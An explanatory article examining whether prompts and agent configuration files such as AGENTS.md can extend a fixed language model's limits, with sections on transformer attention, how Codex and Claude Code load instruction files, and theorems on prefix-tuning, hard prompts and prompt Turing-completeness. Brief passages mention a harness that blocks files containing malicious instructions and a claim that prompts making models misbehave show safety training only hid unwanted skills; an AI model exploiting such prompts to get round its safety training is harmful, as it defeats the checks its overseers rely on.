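# Whether prompts and agent configuration files can change the limits of a fixed AI model

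## What is fixed in a language model and what a prompt or configuration file changes

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains the network and then serves it to everyone, so users generally cannot alter it. They can change the text that goes in by rewording a question, adding standing instructions, or putting a file named AGENTS.md in a software project. A coding agent (a program that lets a model run commands and edit files) loads that file at the start of each session. More than 60,000 open-source projects use such a file, according to the format's website.

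Changing a prompt or configuration file often changes a model's results, but the model's abilities may be the same, because a better prompt may only bring out something the model could already do. Whether text can do more than that depends partly on how these models work and partly on what people mean by a "limit".

### How a transformer produces text

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Before a transformer processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with an integer that points to an entry in the model's vocabulary. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains this step for OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

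Inside the network, each integer selects a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen of them. Every layer has an attention step, in which the vector at each position takes in information from other positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each vector on its own. For the attention step the network computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from each position. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ and mixes the values accordingly:

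$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* counts $n^2$ pairwise relationships for $n$ tokens. In models that generate text from left to right, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. This roughly halves the count, but it still grows with the square of $n$.

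After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One such run, from input to probabilities, is a forward pass, and it yields one next token, which the software draws from those probabilities. The software appends the token to the input and runs the network again. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes 500 forward passes. For an input $x$ and weights $\theta$ (the numbers inside the network that training sets), the probability of an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens is

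$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

### What stays fixed and what varies

A prompt changes $x$ in that formula. It does not change the weights $\theta$ or the architecture, which includes the number of layers, the attention mechanism and the vocabulary. A fixed model is one whose architecture and weights do not change while people use it. If a provider releases a new version under the same product name, that version is a different fixed model.

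Each model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. Bolin notes that input and output both count towards it. Windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens are both in use.

A fixed model can still receive different input text, generate more or fewer tokens before it stops, and have access to different tools through the surrounding software. The software also usually samples each token at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time.

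A language model by itself retains nothing from one call to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a bare model as a "stateless text-completion engine", and according to Bolin, Codex resends the conversation history with every request. An instruction that helped yesterday did not change the weights, so it helps today only if a program puts it into the input again.

A hard prompt consists of ordinary tokens, as a person would type them, and the model looks up a vector for each one. For a soft prompt, an engineer instead trains a few vectors directly and feeds them into the network alongside the vectors of the real text, without changing the weights. The trained vectors need not correspond to any words, so a soft prompt can put the network into states that perhaps no typed text can reach. Everything in an AGENTS.md file is a hard prompt, so a result about soft prompts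 does not automatically apply to it.

### One configuration file from disk to model

A short sample file on the AGENTS.md website lists `pnpm install` as the command for installing dependencies and `pnpm test` for running tests, and it specifies single quotes and no semicolons. The AGENTS.md format is plain Markdown with no required fields.

Codex is a harness, software that gives a model tools, files and memory and runs it in a loop. When a developer starts Codex in a project that contains this file, it first looks for a personal AGENTS.md in the developer's Codex folder. It then checks each folder from the project root down to the working directory, taking at most one file from each. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex joins the files in that order, separated by blank lines, and by default stops adding files once their total size reaches 32 KiB. At roughly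 four characters per token, that is about 8,000 tokens, or 4% of a 200,000-token context window.

OpenAI's guide describes later files as overriding earlier ones. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, explains more precisely that later files take precedence only by position. If the root file prescribes `npm test` and a file further down prescribes `make test-payments` instead, the model receives both lines, one after the other.

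The joined text then takes its place in a longer prompt. Bolin's account and ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* together give the order:

1. a system message from OpenAI's server
2. definitions of the available tools
3. instructions specific to the model
4. a description of the sandbox (the boundary within which commands run) and its permissions
5. any developer instructions from the user's settings
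6. the text of the AGENTS.md files
7. the working directory and the type of command shell
8. the user's request, say to fix a failing test

Each message has a role, and the roles have an order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. The AGENTS.md text and the typed request both have the user role. The server turns all the messages into one sequence of tokens. The network has no separate channel for instructions, so any priority the roles have comes from training.

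The model then generates output, which may be a tool request, for instance to run `pnpm test`. The harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model outputs a message to the user. The line in AGENTS.md only made the model more likely to write that command, which the harness then ran.

Other harnesses handle the same kind of file differently, so two products can load an identical file and give their models different inputs. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code adds the text of its equivalent file, CLAUDE.md, as a user message after the system prompt, with "no guarantee of strict compliance". By default, Claude Code reads a project's AGENTS.md only if it finds no project CLAUDE.md in the working directory or above it. Barbaste and colleagues found that Google's Gemini CLI merges its GEMINI.md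 files into the system prompt itself, while Hermes, from Nous Research, scans each file for signs of malicious instructions and blocks the whole file if it finds any.

The rest of the prompt can also change without the user doing anything. By July 2026, Codex was fetching its model-specific instructions from a remote catalogue, so OpenAI could revise them without releasing a new version of the program.

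### Where text ends and code begins

The terms for these layers overlap in everyday use. The table sets out how they differ.

| Term | What it is | Can it bring executable code? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The input text; in a narrower sense, the user's part of it | No |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the developer or provider places before the user's message | No |
| Configuration file | A text file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that an agent loads as standing instructions for a project | No |
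| Skill | A folder of written procedures, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load for a class of tasks | Yes |
| Harness | The software around a model that gives it tools, files and memory, and runs it in a loop | Yes, it is code |

Under the Agent Skills format, a skill loads in stages, and only its name and description enter the context at the start. When a task matches the description, the agent loads the main instruction file, SKILL.md, then opens other files or runs scripts as needed. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill for filling in PDF forms that includes a Python script to extract every form field from a document. The agent can run the script without loading either the script or the PDF into the context, so the model needs only the output. The script does nothing unless a harness runs it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues,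 2026) accordingly defines a skill as neither weights nor, by itself, a tool.

A harness can be very small. Mini-SWE-Agent, one of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined, is about 100 lines of code that run a loop around a single tool, the command line. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) exclude from the harness the weights, the training data and the environment in which the agent works, such as the code it edits. They acknowledge that this boundary blurs because developers now train models with particular harnesses in mind.

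They also count standing instructions as one of the harness's eight components, so an experiment that changes "the harness" may have changed code, text or both. Only the code can enforce anything. For a step that must happen every time, Anthropic's documentation recommends a hook rather than a line in CLAUDE.md. A hook is a command that the harness runs at a set point, regardless of what the model generates.

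### Elicitation and capability gain

Elicitation means getting a model to show more of an ability it already has. A capability gain is an increase in what a model or system can do at all. The distinction depends on when a model counts as having an ability.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a formal test for whether a model has a capability. The model's average score across a range of questions and prompts must be significantly above a baseline and remain so after small changes of wording. The second condition guards against prompt sensitivity, the degree to which results change when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning. The paper calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (intervening on the network's internal vectors) can elicit it, and absent if it requires training. Under these definitions, no prompt could give a fixed model a new capability, because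 anything a prompt brought out would count as latent. The definitions may be sensible for other purposes, but using them here would assume an answer to the question of whether prompts can change a fixed model's limits.

Measuring capability as a probability of success allows finer distinctions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates tasks that a model has effectively no chance of solving from tasks that it solves reliably, meaning with at least a set probability. On this scale, a prompt that raises success from 2% to 60% looks like elicitation, while a rise from practically zero to 60% may be a capability gain.

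Repeated attempts show why the starting point matters. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A rare ability may look absent after a single attempt. If $p$ is 2%, one attempt nearly always fails, but a hundred attempts include at least one success about 87% of the time.

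However, $p$ depends on the prompt as well as the weights. Nobody can try every prompt, so repeated failures never quite prove that a model lacks an ability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this problem in safety testing, where evaluators want to know the score that a motivated attacker could reach. The paper acknowledges that there is always some further way to raise the score, so evaluators have no clear point at which to stop looking. It counts fine-tuning, which is further training of the weights, as a method of elicitation. For a fixed model, the term must cover only methods that leave the weights unchanged.

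### Three things that "limit" can mean

Take a concrete task: finding the median, or middle value, of 501 numbers.

If the model has to give the answer as its next token, it must do all the work in one forward pass, which is a single trip through its layers. The *single-pass limit* is what the model can compute in one such pass. A prompt can change which computation the layers carry out, and a longer prompt gives the network more positions to process in parallel. But no prompt adds a layer, so the number of sequential steps a pass can perform stays the same.

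The model could instead write the numbers out in order and then pick the 251st. Intermediate text that a model writes before its answer and can read back is called a chain of thought, and the *chain-of-thought limit* is what a model can do by writing and rereading its own text. Each written token brings another forward pass that can build on the earlier ones, so a network with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens has up to 80,000 layer steps in sequence, compared with 80 in a single pass. However, a result from the last layer gets back to the first only through the chosen token, which carries less than 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 entries. The context window also caps the length of the text, and an early mistake can ruin everything after it. Prompts can affect this limit by leading the model to write out more steps or follow a particular procedure.

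If the model has access to a command line, it can write a two-line script, which the harness runs to return the exact median. The *system limit* is what a model can do with tools and outside information. Anthropic makes the same point about sorting, which takes far more computation when a model does it token by token than when an ordinary sorting program does it. Outside information can also come from text alone. One line of AGENTS.md can supply a private project's test command, which is not in the weights of a model that never trained on that project.

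A model's context window is fixed, but a harness can let a system continue working past that limit. It can summarise a conversation that has nearly filled the window and start a fresh one from the summary, which Anthropic calls compaction, or it can let the model keep notes in a file. An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile-software tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in the harness OpenCode and 12% in Cursor, though they caution that the comparison did not match the two harnesses for computing power.

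There are three competing views on what prompts and configuration files can do. The first is that a prompt can only draw out abilities that training put into the weights. In the second, the fixed model is like a computer and the prompt is like a program, so new instructions can make the same network compute something new. The third is that the limit belongs to the whole system of model, harness, tools and information, so it is wrong to measure the model alone.

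## The view that a prompt can only draw out what training put there

The first view grew out of a dispute over in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt. OpenAI's 2020 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* demonstrated this with GPT-3, and its title implies that the model learns the task as it processes the examples. The rival interpretation is that the model learned the task during pretraining (the main stage of training, on large amounts of text), and that the examples only indicate which task the user wants.

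### Examples as a way of locating a task

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, used French-to-English translation to argue that examples in a prompt draw out abilities the model already has. A handful of sentence pairs cannot teach French, so the vocabulary and grammar must come from the weights. In that case, a clear label for the task should work about as well as examples. They tested a prompt containing only "French:", the sentence, and "English:". On the larger of two GPT-3 models, it scored 33.3 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 27.9 for ten examples in OpenAI's original format. Adding one example to their own prompt lowered its score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as the start of a continuing story.

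This evidence is fairly thin. They ran one task and could not repeat OpenAI's test with 64 examples, for which OpenAI had reported a score of 38.3. Examples may well add something beyond naming the task.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), researchers replaced the correct labels on the examples in a prompt with random ones, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". The models did about as well as with correct labels, but much worse when every example repeated the test question in place of its own input. It seems that the examples showed the models what kind of text to expect, while the rule linking inputs to labels came from pretraining. This cannot hold for every task, because if a user invents a code in which "blick" marks a positive review, the examples can convey it only through their labels.

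Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the idea a mathematical form. In their account, every pretraining document has a hidden concept $\theta$, such as "short biography", that governs how its text continues. To predict the next word well, a network must infer the concept from the text so far. It does the same with a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was":

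$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_\theta P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

Xie and colleagues proved that, if the concepts differ enough from one another, the weight on every wrong concept shrinks towards zero as the examples accumulate. By Bayes' rule, $P(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$ is proportional to $P(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$, so if pretraining gave a concept zero probability, no prompt can raise it. This is the strictest form of the view that a prompt can only draw out what training put there. However, the proof assumes that the prompt's concept is one of the pretraining concepts, so it does not show that models never go beyond them.

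*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) contains a small example in which the limit of prompting is exact. Researchers trained a network to predict flips of coins whose probability of heads, $p$, was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The new task used only two coins, for example one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. An ideal predictor for this task starts with its weight split between those two values. But after $h$ heads and $t$ tails in its prompt, a predictor trained on all coins gives each value of $p$ a weight proportional to $p^h(1-p)^t$, which has a single peak, so no sequence of flips can produce the two peaks the task requires. Soft prompts improved the predictions but could not reach the optimum.

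Later work corrected the idea that a model can only choose from a fixed set of tasks. As Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) note in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, transformers can fit a linear model to number pairs in the prompt by imitating gradient descent, a standard learning algorithm. The coefficients can be new each time, so the network is not recalling them from training. It learned the fitting procedure in pretraining and applies it to the data in the prompt. The more defensible version of the first view is therefore that a prompt can add new information, but the weights must already contain the procedures for using it.

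### What a prefix does to an attention layer

Petrov and colleagues also proposed a mechanism that would explain this. They analysed prefix-tuning, in which an engineer trains vectors that sit before the input at every layer, whereas a soft prompt has them only at the bottom layer. Any typed prompt corresponds to some soft prompt, and any soft prompt to some prefix. So if no prefix can do something, no AGENTS.md file placed before the same text can do it either.

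In the attention formula from the previous section, write $e_{ij}$ for $\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})$, so that $a_{ij} = e_{ij} / \sum_r e_{ir}$, where $r$ runs over the content, meaning the text after the prompt. Now add one prefix vector at position 0. Its score $e_{i0}$ joins the denominator, and the numerators for the content stay as they were:

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{e_{ij}}{e_{i0} + \sum_r e_{ir}} = (1-\alpha_i)\,a_{ij}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e_{i0}}{e_{i0} + \sum_r e_{ir}}$$

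Here $\alpha_i$ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. With $o_i$ for the layer's original output at position $i$ and $v_0$ for the prefix's value vector, the new output is

$$o'_i = (1-\alpha_i)\,o_i + \alpha_i v_0$$

Suppose a token splits its attention 60%, 30% and 10% among three content tokens, and a prefix then takes half. The shares become 30%, 15% and 5%, still in the ratio 6:3:1. The prefix scales down the old output and adds a vector in the direction $v_0$, which is the same for every input, so the content affects only the vector's length.

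A prefix of $n$ vectors can shift the attention output along a mixture of $n$ directions. Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes made little use of this flexibility, because the split of attention among the prefix vectors hardly varied with the input. Retraining the weights, by contrast, changes the queries and keys and can reorder the attention completely.

They tested the idea on small transformers. A one-layer network that had learned to sort ten digits in ascending order got 91% of sequences right. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, while training only a one-vector prefix for that task gave 0%. Another one-layer network had learned four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding 1 and adding 2. With no indication of which task to do, it scored about 25% on each. A trained prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%.

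A prefix could also make a network combine tasks it had learned. A 40-layer network trained on the same four tasks reached 93% accuracy on sorting in ascending order and then adding 1, a combination it had never seen. But with a prefix trained to count how often each digit occurs in the sequence, it reached only 1%. A shortage of trainable parameters does not explain this failure. In a four-layer network, LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, reached 92% on the counting task with the same number of trained parameters as a prefix that scored 0%.

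An earlier experiment on a larger network supports the same conclusion. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), prefixes trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights barely beat always guessing the most common answer. On the normally trained GPT-2, the same method outperformed the others in the comparison. A prefix seems to achieve very little without trained weights to act on.

Petrov and colleagues also conclude that if prompts can only draw out skills the model already has, then prompts that get a model to misbehave show that its safety training hid the unwanted skill without removing it.

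### What the formula implies for deeper networks

The derivation assumes that the content's own vectors are the same with and without the prefix, which is true at the first attention layer. By the second layer, each content vector already contains some of the prefix. Petrov and colleagues worked out this case for two attention layers with nothing in between. If $H$ is the matrix that combines the second layer's query and key weights, the score between positions $i$ and $j$, before scaling, becomes

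$$\big(\alpha_i v_0 + (1-\alpha_i)\,o_i\big)^{\top} H \,\big(\alpha_j v_0 + (1-\alpha_j)\,o_j\big)$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms. One compares the prefix with itself, two compare the prefix with a single content token, and one compares the two content tokens with each other. The prefix can therefore make a particular token attract more or less attention in the second layer, so the ratios between content tokens can change. The prefix cannot change $H$, the rule by which the layer compares two tokens. Feed-forward steps and further layers complicate these effects, and Petrov and colleagues have no proof of a limit for deep networks in general.

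Measurements on large models confirm the gap. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, found that trained prefixes change the attention patterns of deep language models considerably, and that longer prefixes change them more, but prefix-tuning still performed worse than LoRA. They attribute the worse performance to the trade-off in $\alpha_i$, where attention that goes to the prefix is no longer available for the input, so a long prefix or a long input leaves too little attention for the other.

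The proof covers only text placed before the content. If a user pastes a document and types a question after it, the vectors at the question's positions depend on the document, so they are not a fixed prefix. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether such prompts can do more.

The formula is also for fixed content. But when a model writes a chain of thought, the prompt influences which tokens it writes, and those tokens become new content for every later forward pass. The result therefore applies to the single-pass limit and does not directly constrain the chain-of-thought limit.

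### Two examples that no prompt can handle

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) constructed a two-example task that a one-layer transformer cannot solve with any prompt, however long, because of the shared push.

Both inputs have two tokens and end in the same one: $[x_1, x_0]$ and $[x_2, x_0]$. The network must produce a different specified output at $x_0$ in each case. Let $u$ be what $x_0$ would obtain by attending to the prompt alone. Since the last token and the prompt are the same in both examples, so is $u$. The attention output in example $i$ is then

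$$o'_i = (1-\alpha_i)\,o_i + \alpha_i u, \qquad i = 1, 2$$

The required outputs correspond to attention outputs $t_1$ and $t_2$. The model gets the first example right only if $u$ lies on the line from $o_1$ through $t_1$, beyond $t_1$, and the second only if $u$ lies on the line from $o_2$ through $t_2$, beyond $t_2$. In three or more dimensions, two such rays usually do not intersect, and Wang and colleagues chose the examples so that they don't. A longer prompt offers more choices of $u$, but none of them lies on both rays.

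The proof assumes, among other things, that the attention matrices have full rank and that the feed-forward step does not map too many different vectors to the same output. In experiments with ten-dimensional vectors, lengthening a soft prompt stopped reducing the error after a certain point, whereas applying LoRA to the feed-forward step reduced it to nearly zero.

The argument does not hold as stated once there is a second layer, because the vector at $x_0$ differs between the two examples after the first layer, and the same prompt can then affect the two vectors differently. Wang and colleagues proved a multi-layer version only under strong conditions on the weights and a cap on the size of the prompt vectors. But they also proved that one can build a transformer for which soft prompts approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions. What a prompt can do therefore depends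 heavily on the network.

### Hard prompts in transformers of any depth

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved limits for prompts made of ordinary typed tokens, without restricting the model's number of layers. In their setting, a task is a finite list of questions, each with one exact answer text, and the same prompt precedes every question. A prompt solves the task if the loss, $-\ln P(\text{answer})$, averaged over the questions, is at most a chosen value. The prompt must be polynomial, meaning that its length is at most $c\,\ell^{\,d}$, where $\ell$ is the length of the longest answer and $c$ and $d$ are constants.

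Their first theorem shows that deciding whether any polynomial prompt reaches a given loss is NP-complete, and that finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do either efficiently in every case. The proof converts a logic puzzle into a transformer and a task for which a working prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Even a task with a single question can be this hard. But the proof uses a network built around the puzzle, so this is a worst case, and finding a good prompt for a real model may be much easier. The theorem also gives the first view less support than it might appear to, because a prompt that nobody can find may still exist.

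Another theorem shows that for some lists of questions, no transformer exists that can reach a given loss on every possible set of answers with prompts of polynomial length, whatever the constants. The proof uses two questions for which the model's outputs become more and more alike as the prompt grows. The theorem depends on allowing answers of any length. If the answers have a maximum length and no question is the beginning of another, someone who knows the questions in advance can build a transformer that the right prompt will steer to any set of answers.

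A prompt much shorter than the answer ($d$ below 1) can improve the average loss per token only slightly once the answers are long enough. This is because attention shares add up to 1 and the scores in a fixed network have a maximum, so a 20-token instruction gets a smaller share as the answer grows.

The practical importance of this is unclear. The theorem guarantees that a sufficient answer length exists for each network, but that length may exceed any real context window. A slight improvement per token can also add up. If a prompt lowers the loss by 0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens, the total falls by 10, and the whole answer becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more likely. A few early tokens may also determine which method the model uses for the rest of the answer.

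When the prompt is much longer than the answer, the dilution affects the question instead. If a long enough prompt leads the model to a certain answer for one question, the model gives that answer nearly the same probability for any other question with the same length and last token. With $N$ such questions and $N$ different answers, the loss cannot fall noticeably below $\ln N$, the loss from random guessing among the answers. How long is "long enough" again depends on unspecified constants. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's ($d = 1$) can avoid both problems, but Yu and colleagues prove this only for particular transformers that they construct.

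They also ran a small test on 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table shows how many each model solved at the first attempt.

| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| "Please provide a strict proof step by step" | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| A hint for that problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| The hints for all 90 problems | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

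The short instruction changed nothing, even when the models had ten attempts. The hints helped enormously, but Yu and colleagues had taken them from the answers, so the gain comes from giving the model part of the solution. The longest prompt did not force a single answer either. It did worse than the individual hints, in part because models applied the hint for a different problem, but much better than no prompt.

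The last group of results asks whether a prompt that works on a sample of questions will work on new ones. For a vocabulary of $T$ tokens, prompts of up to $L$ tokens and $N$ sampled questions, the success rate on the sample differs from the true rate, with probability $1-\delta$, by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{8L\ln(T+1)} + \sqrt{0.5\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The number of questions must therefore exceed the length of the prompt, up to constant factors. Yu and colleagues show that this requirement is unavoidable in general by constructing a transformer for which a long prompt can store the sampled answers. For 50-token prompts and a vocabulary of 100,000, a guarantee to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 480,000 questions. The number is high because the bound covers every possible prompt at once, including one that a search program picked to fit the sample. Someone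 who writes a prompt before testing it on fresh questions needs fewer than 200 for the same guarantee, by a standard statistical bound.

### Counting prompts

If the software always picks the most likely token, each prompt produces one fixed set of answers, so a model of any architecture cannot have more behaviours than there are prompts.

For example, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $100{,}000^{50} = 10^{250}$ prompts of 50 tokens, or about $2^{830}$. A list of 1,000 yes-or-no questions has $2^{1000}$ possible answer sheets. Even if every prompt led to a different sheet, the prompts would produce fewer than one sheet in $10^{51}$.

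Yu and colleagues prove a version of this for single answers. For any transformer and any question, there is some long enough answer that no much shorter prompt can produce. Petrov and colleagues show the same limit using prompts, questions and answers of one token each. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V$ prompts but $V^V$ ways to assign an answer to each question. Real networks don't even produce a different output for each prompt. When Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a prompt, they got only 24,426 different continuations.

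But the count restricts only very short prompts. There are more than $2^{1000}$ possible prompts of 61 tokens. An AGENTS.md file of 8,000 tokens, roughly the most that Codex loads by default, can carry up to about 133,000 bits. That is enough in principle to specify that many yes-or-no answers, though the network might not act on them.

### The reply: useful tasks are not arbitrary

Nearly all the answer sheets that a 50-token prompt cannot produce are useless random strings of yes and no. Useful tasks usually follow a rule. For example, the seven-word instruction "Answer yes if the number is prime" determines the answers to all 1,000 questions, provided that the network can test for primes. The counting argument also applies to a person given a 50-token instruction, yet people do not usually conclude that written instructions cannot teach anything new.

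The same reply works against the theorem that polynomial prompts cannot solve every task, since "every task" includes every arbitrary pairing of questions and answers. The results of Petrov and colleagues are harder to dismiss this way, because their prefix failed at a sensible task, sorting in descending order. But their network had one layer and was trained only on ascending sorts, whereas a large language model's training data includes many descriptions, programs and examples of both orders. Petrov and colleagues say that they studied mostly toy problems, and they leave open how far the limits apply to large models.

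A defender of the first view can accept all this and answer that the large model succeeds because pretraining gave it the necessary procedures. But those procedures may be very general. If the weights contain a procedure for following written steps, a prompt could spell out an algorithm that appears nowhere in the training data, and the model might carry it out. The defender can consistently call that elicitation, but then the first view rules out very little. Researchers have proved that prompting is Turing complete for some specially constructed transformers, meaning that a suitable prompt can make the fixed network carry out any computation.

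## The view that instructions can make a fixed model compute something new

The second view compares the prompt to a program and the fixed model to the computer that runs it. A computer runs a program as a long series of small steps, so the comparison holds only if a model can do the same. That depends largely on whether the model writes anything before its answer.

### What one forward pass cannot do

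Researchers often study this question with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, so a network must use every bit.

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019), Hahn proved that a transformer with hard attention cannot compute parity for strings of every length. In hard attention, each attention step reads only the highest-scoring position instead of a weighted mixture of positions. The proof fixes some input bits so that the first layer's attention lands on them and misses most of the others. That layer then contributes so little that the proof can remove it and repeat the argument on the next. After the last layer, the output depends on only a few of the bits that are still free, but parity depends on all of them.

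This proof does not cover real models, because they use softmax attention, which mixes all positions. Softmax has a different problem. An attention step that weights all bits equally computes their average, and flipping one bit moves the average of $n$ bits by only $1/n$. With eight bits, the network has to tell 5/8 from 4/8, but with 1,000 bits, it has to tell 501/1,000 from 500/1,000. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) explains Hahn's result that the network's confidence in such cases falls towards that of a coin toss as the strings get longer.

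Chiang and Cholak also constructed a transformer that gets parity right every time, and they restored its confidence with layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales vectors. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) contains a three-layer construction. Some later papers go too far in citing Hahn for the claim that no transformer can compute parity in a single pass.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a more general limit. If the numbers inside the network have limited precision, a circuit of constant depth can reproduce any single forward pass. Each gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1, and the depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. Longer inputs need more gates, but the depth stays the same. Parity has a circuit of this kind. Under a widely held assumption in complexity theory, some other simple-sounding tasks do not, such as tracking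 five cups through a long series of arbitrary shuffles. Better wording cannot remove this limit, because a prompt is part of the circuit's input.

### How written steps lift the limit

Suppose a prompt tells the model to read the string 10110101 from left to right and, after each digit, write 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even.

| Bit read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
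| Tally written | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last tally is 1, so the string has an odd number of 1s (five). If $x_i$ is the $i$-th bit and $s_i$ the tally after it, then

$$s_i = s_{i-1} \oplus x_i$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match. Each forward pass only has to find two tokens and compare them, and that comparison is no harder for a string of 1,000 bits than for one of eight. The longer string just takes more passes, so the network's depth no longer sets the limit.

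Merrill and Sabharwal proved more generally that, for any Turing machine (a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules), some transformer can reproduce $t$ of its steps by writing a number of tokens proportional to $t$. But proofs of this type build a different network for each task, with the program in the weights, so they don't show that a prompt could supply the program.

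### One network for every program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that a prompt can. They constructed a single finite transformer $\Gamma$ that can compute any function a computer program can compute, given the right prompt. For every such function $\varphi$ there is a prompt $\pi_\varphi$ such that, for every input $x$,

$$\mathrm{readout}\big(\mathrm{generate}_\Gamma(\pi_\varphi \cdot \mathrm{tokenize}(x))\big) = \varphi(x)$$

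Here "tokenize" turns the input into tokens, the dot joins two pieces of text, and "readout" extracts the answer from the network's output. The network is the same for all functions, and the prompt is the same for all inputs to a function. The prompt cannot list the answer for every input, because there may be infinitely many inputs.

The construction starts with a programming language. Ordinary Turing machines can have any number of states and tapes, which makes them awkward to describe in a fixed vocabulary. Qiu and colleagues therefore designed a machine with exactly two tapes, A and B, each an endless row of cells that contain 0 or 1. Its programs are numbered lists of instructions. Each instruction moves one cell left or right on a tape, writes a 0 or a 1, jumps to another instruction if the current cell has a certain value, or halts.

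The prompt spells out this program. Each simple instruction has its own token, and a jump uses a row of plus or minus signs to give the distance. The whole vocabulary has 23 tokens. Here is a fragment in this language that updates the parity tally for one bit, with the bit on tape A and the tally on tape B:

| No. | Instruction | Tokens in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | If the cell on A is 0, jump to 5 | `A! + + + + + @` |
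| 1 | If the cell on B is 1, jump to 4 | `B? + + + @` |
| 2 | Write 1 on B | `B1` |
| 3 | If the cell on B is 1, jump to 5 | `B? + + @` |
| 4 | Write 0 on B | `B0` |
| 5 | Move right on A | `AR` |

A complete program would also need a loop and a way to detect the end of the string. The construction stores each input bit in two cells so that the program can detect the end.

The network runs the program by writing a log of it as a chain of thought. If the bit is 1 and the tally is 0, the log for this fragment is `/ / B1 = + + @ AR`. A slash records a jump not taken, and an equals sign records a jump taken. The network does not store the tapes, so when it needs the content of a cell, its attention steps work out the current position from the moves in the log and look up what the program wrote there. The input is also written as a log, that of an imaginary program that has just written the input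 onto tape A, so a new input requires no change to the prompt. After the halt instruction, the network writes out the answer.

A computation that takes $t$ steps on a Turing machine with two tapes requires $O(t)$ written tokens, meaning at most a constant times $t$. If the machine has more tapes, the number of tokens rises to $O(t \log t)$, because a two-tape machine has to simulate the others. For a million steps, $t \log_2 t$ is about 20 million, which must still be multiplied by a constant. That constant may well be large, because the translation uses 27 instructions for each state of a two-tape machine, and a jump across 300 instructions adds 300 plus or minus signs to the log every time the program takes it.

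The theorem also rests on assumptions that no deployed model meets. Qiu and colleagues set the weights by hand, and training might never produce anything like them. The log can grow without limit, so it can exceed any real context window. The proof uses exact arithmetic and hardmax attention, which puts all attention on the highest-scoring position or splits it equally among tied positions.

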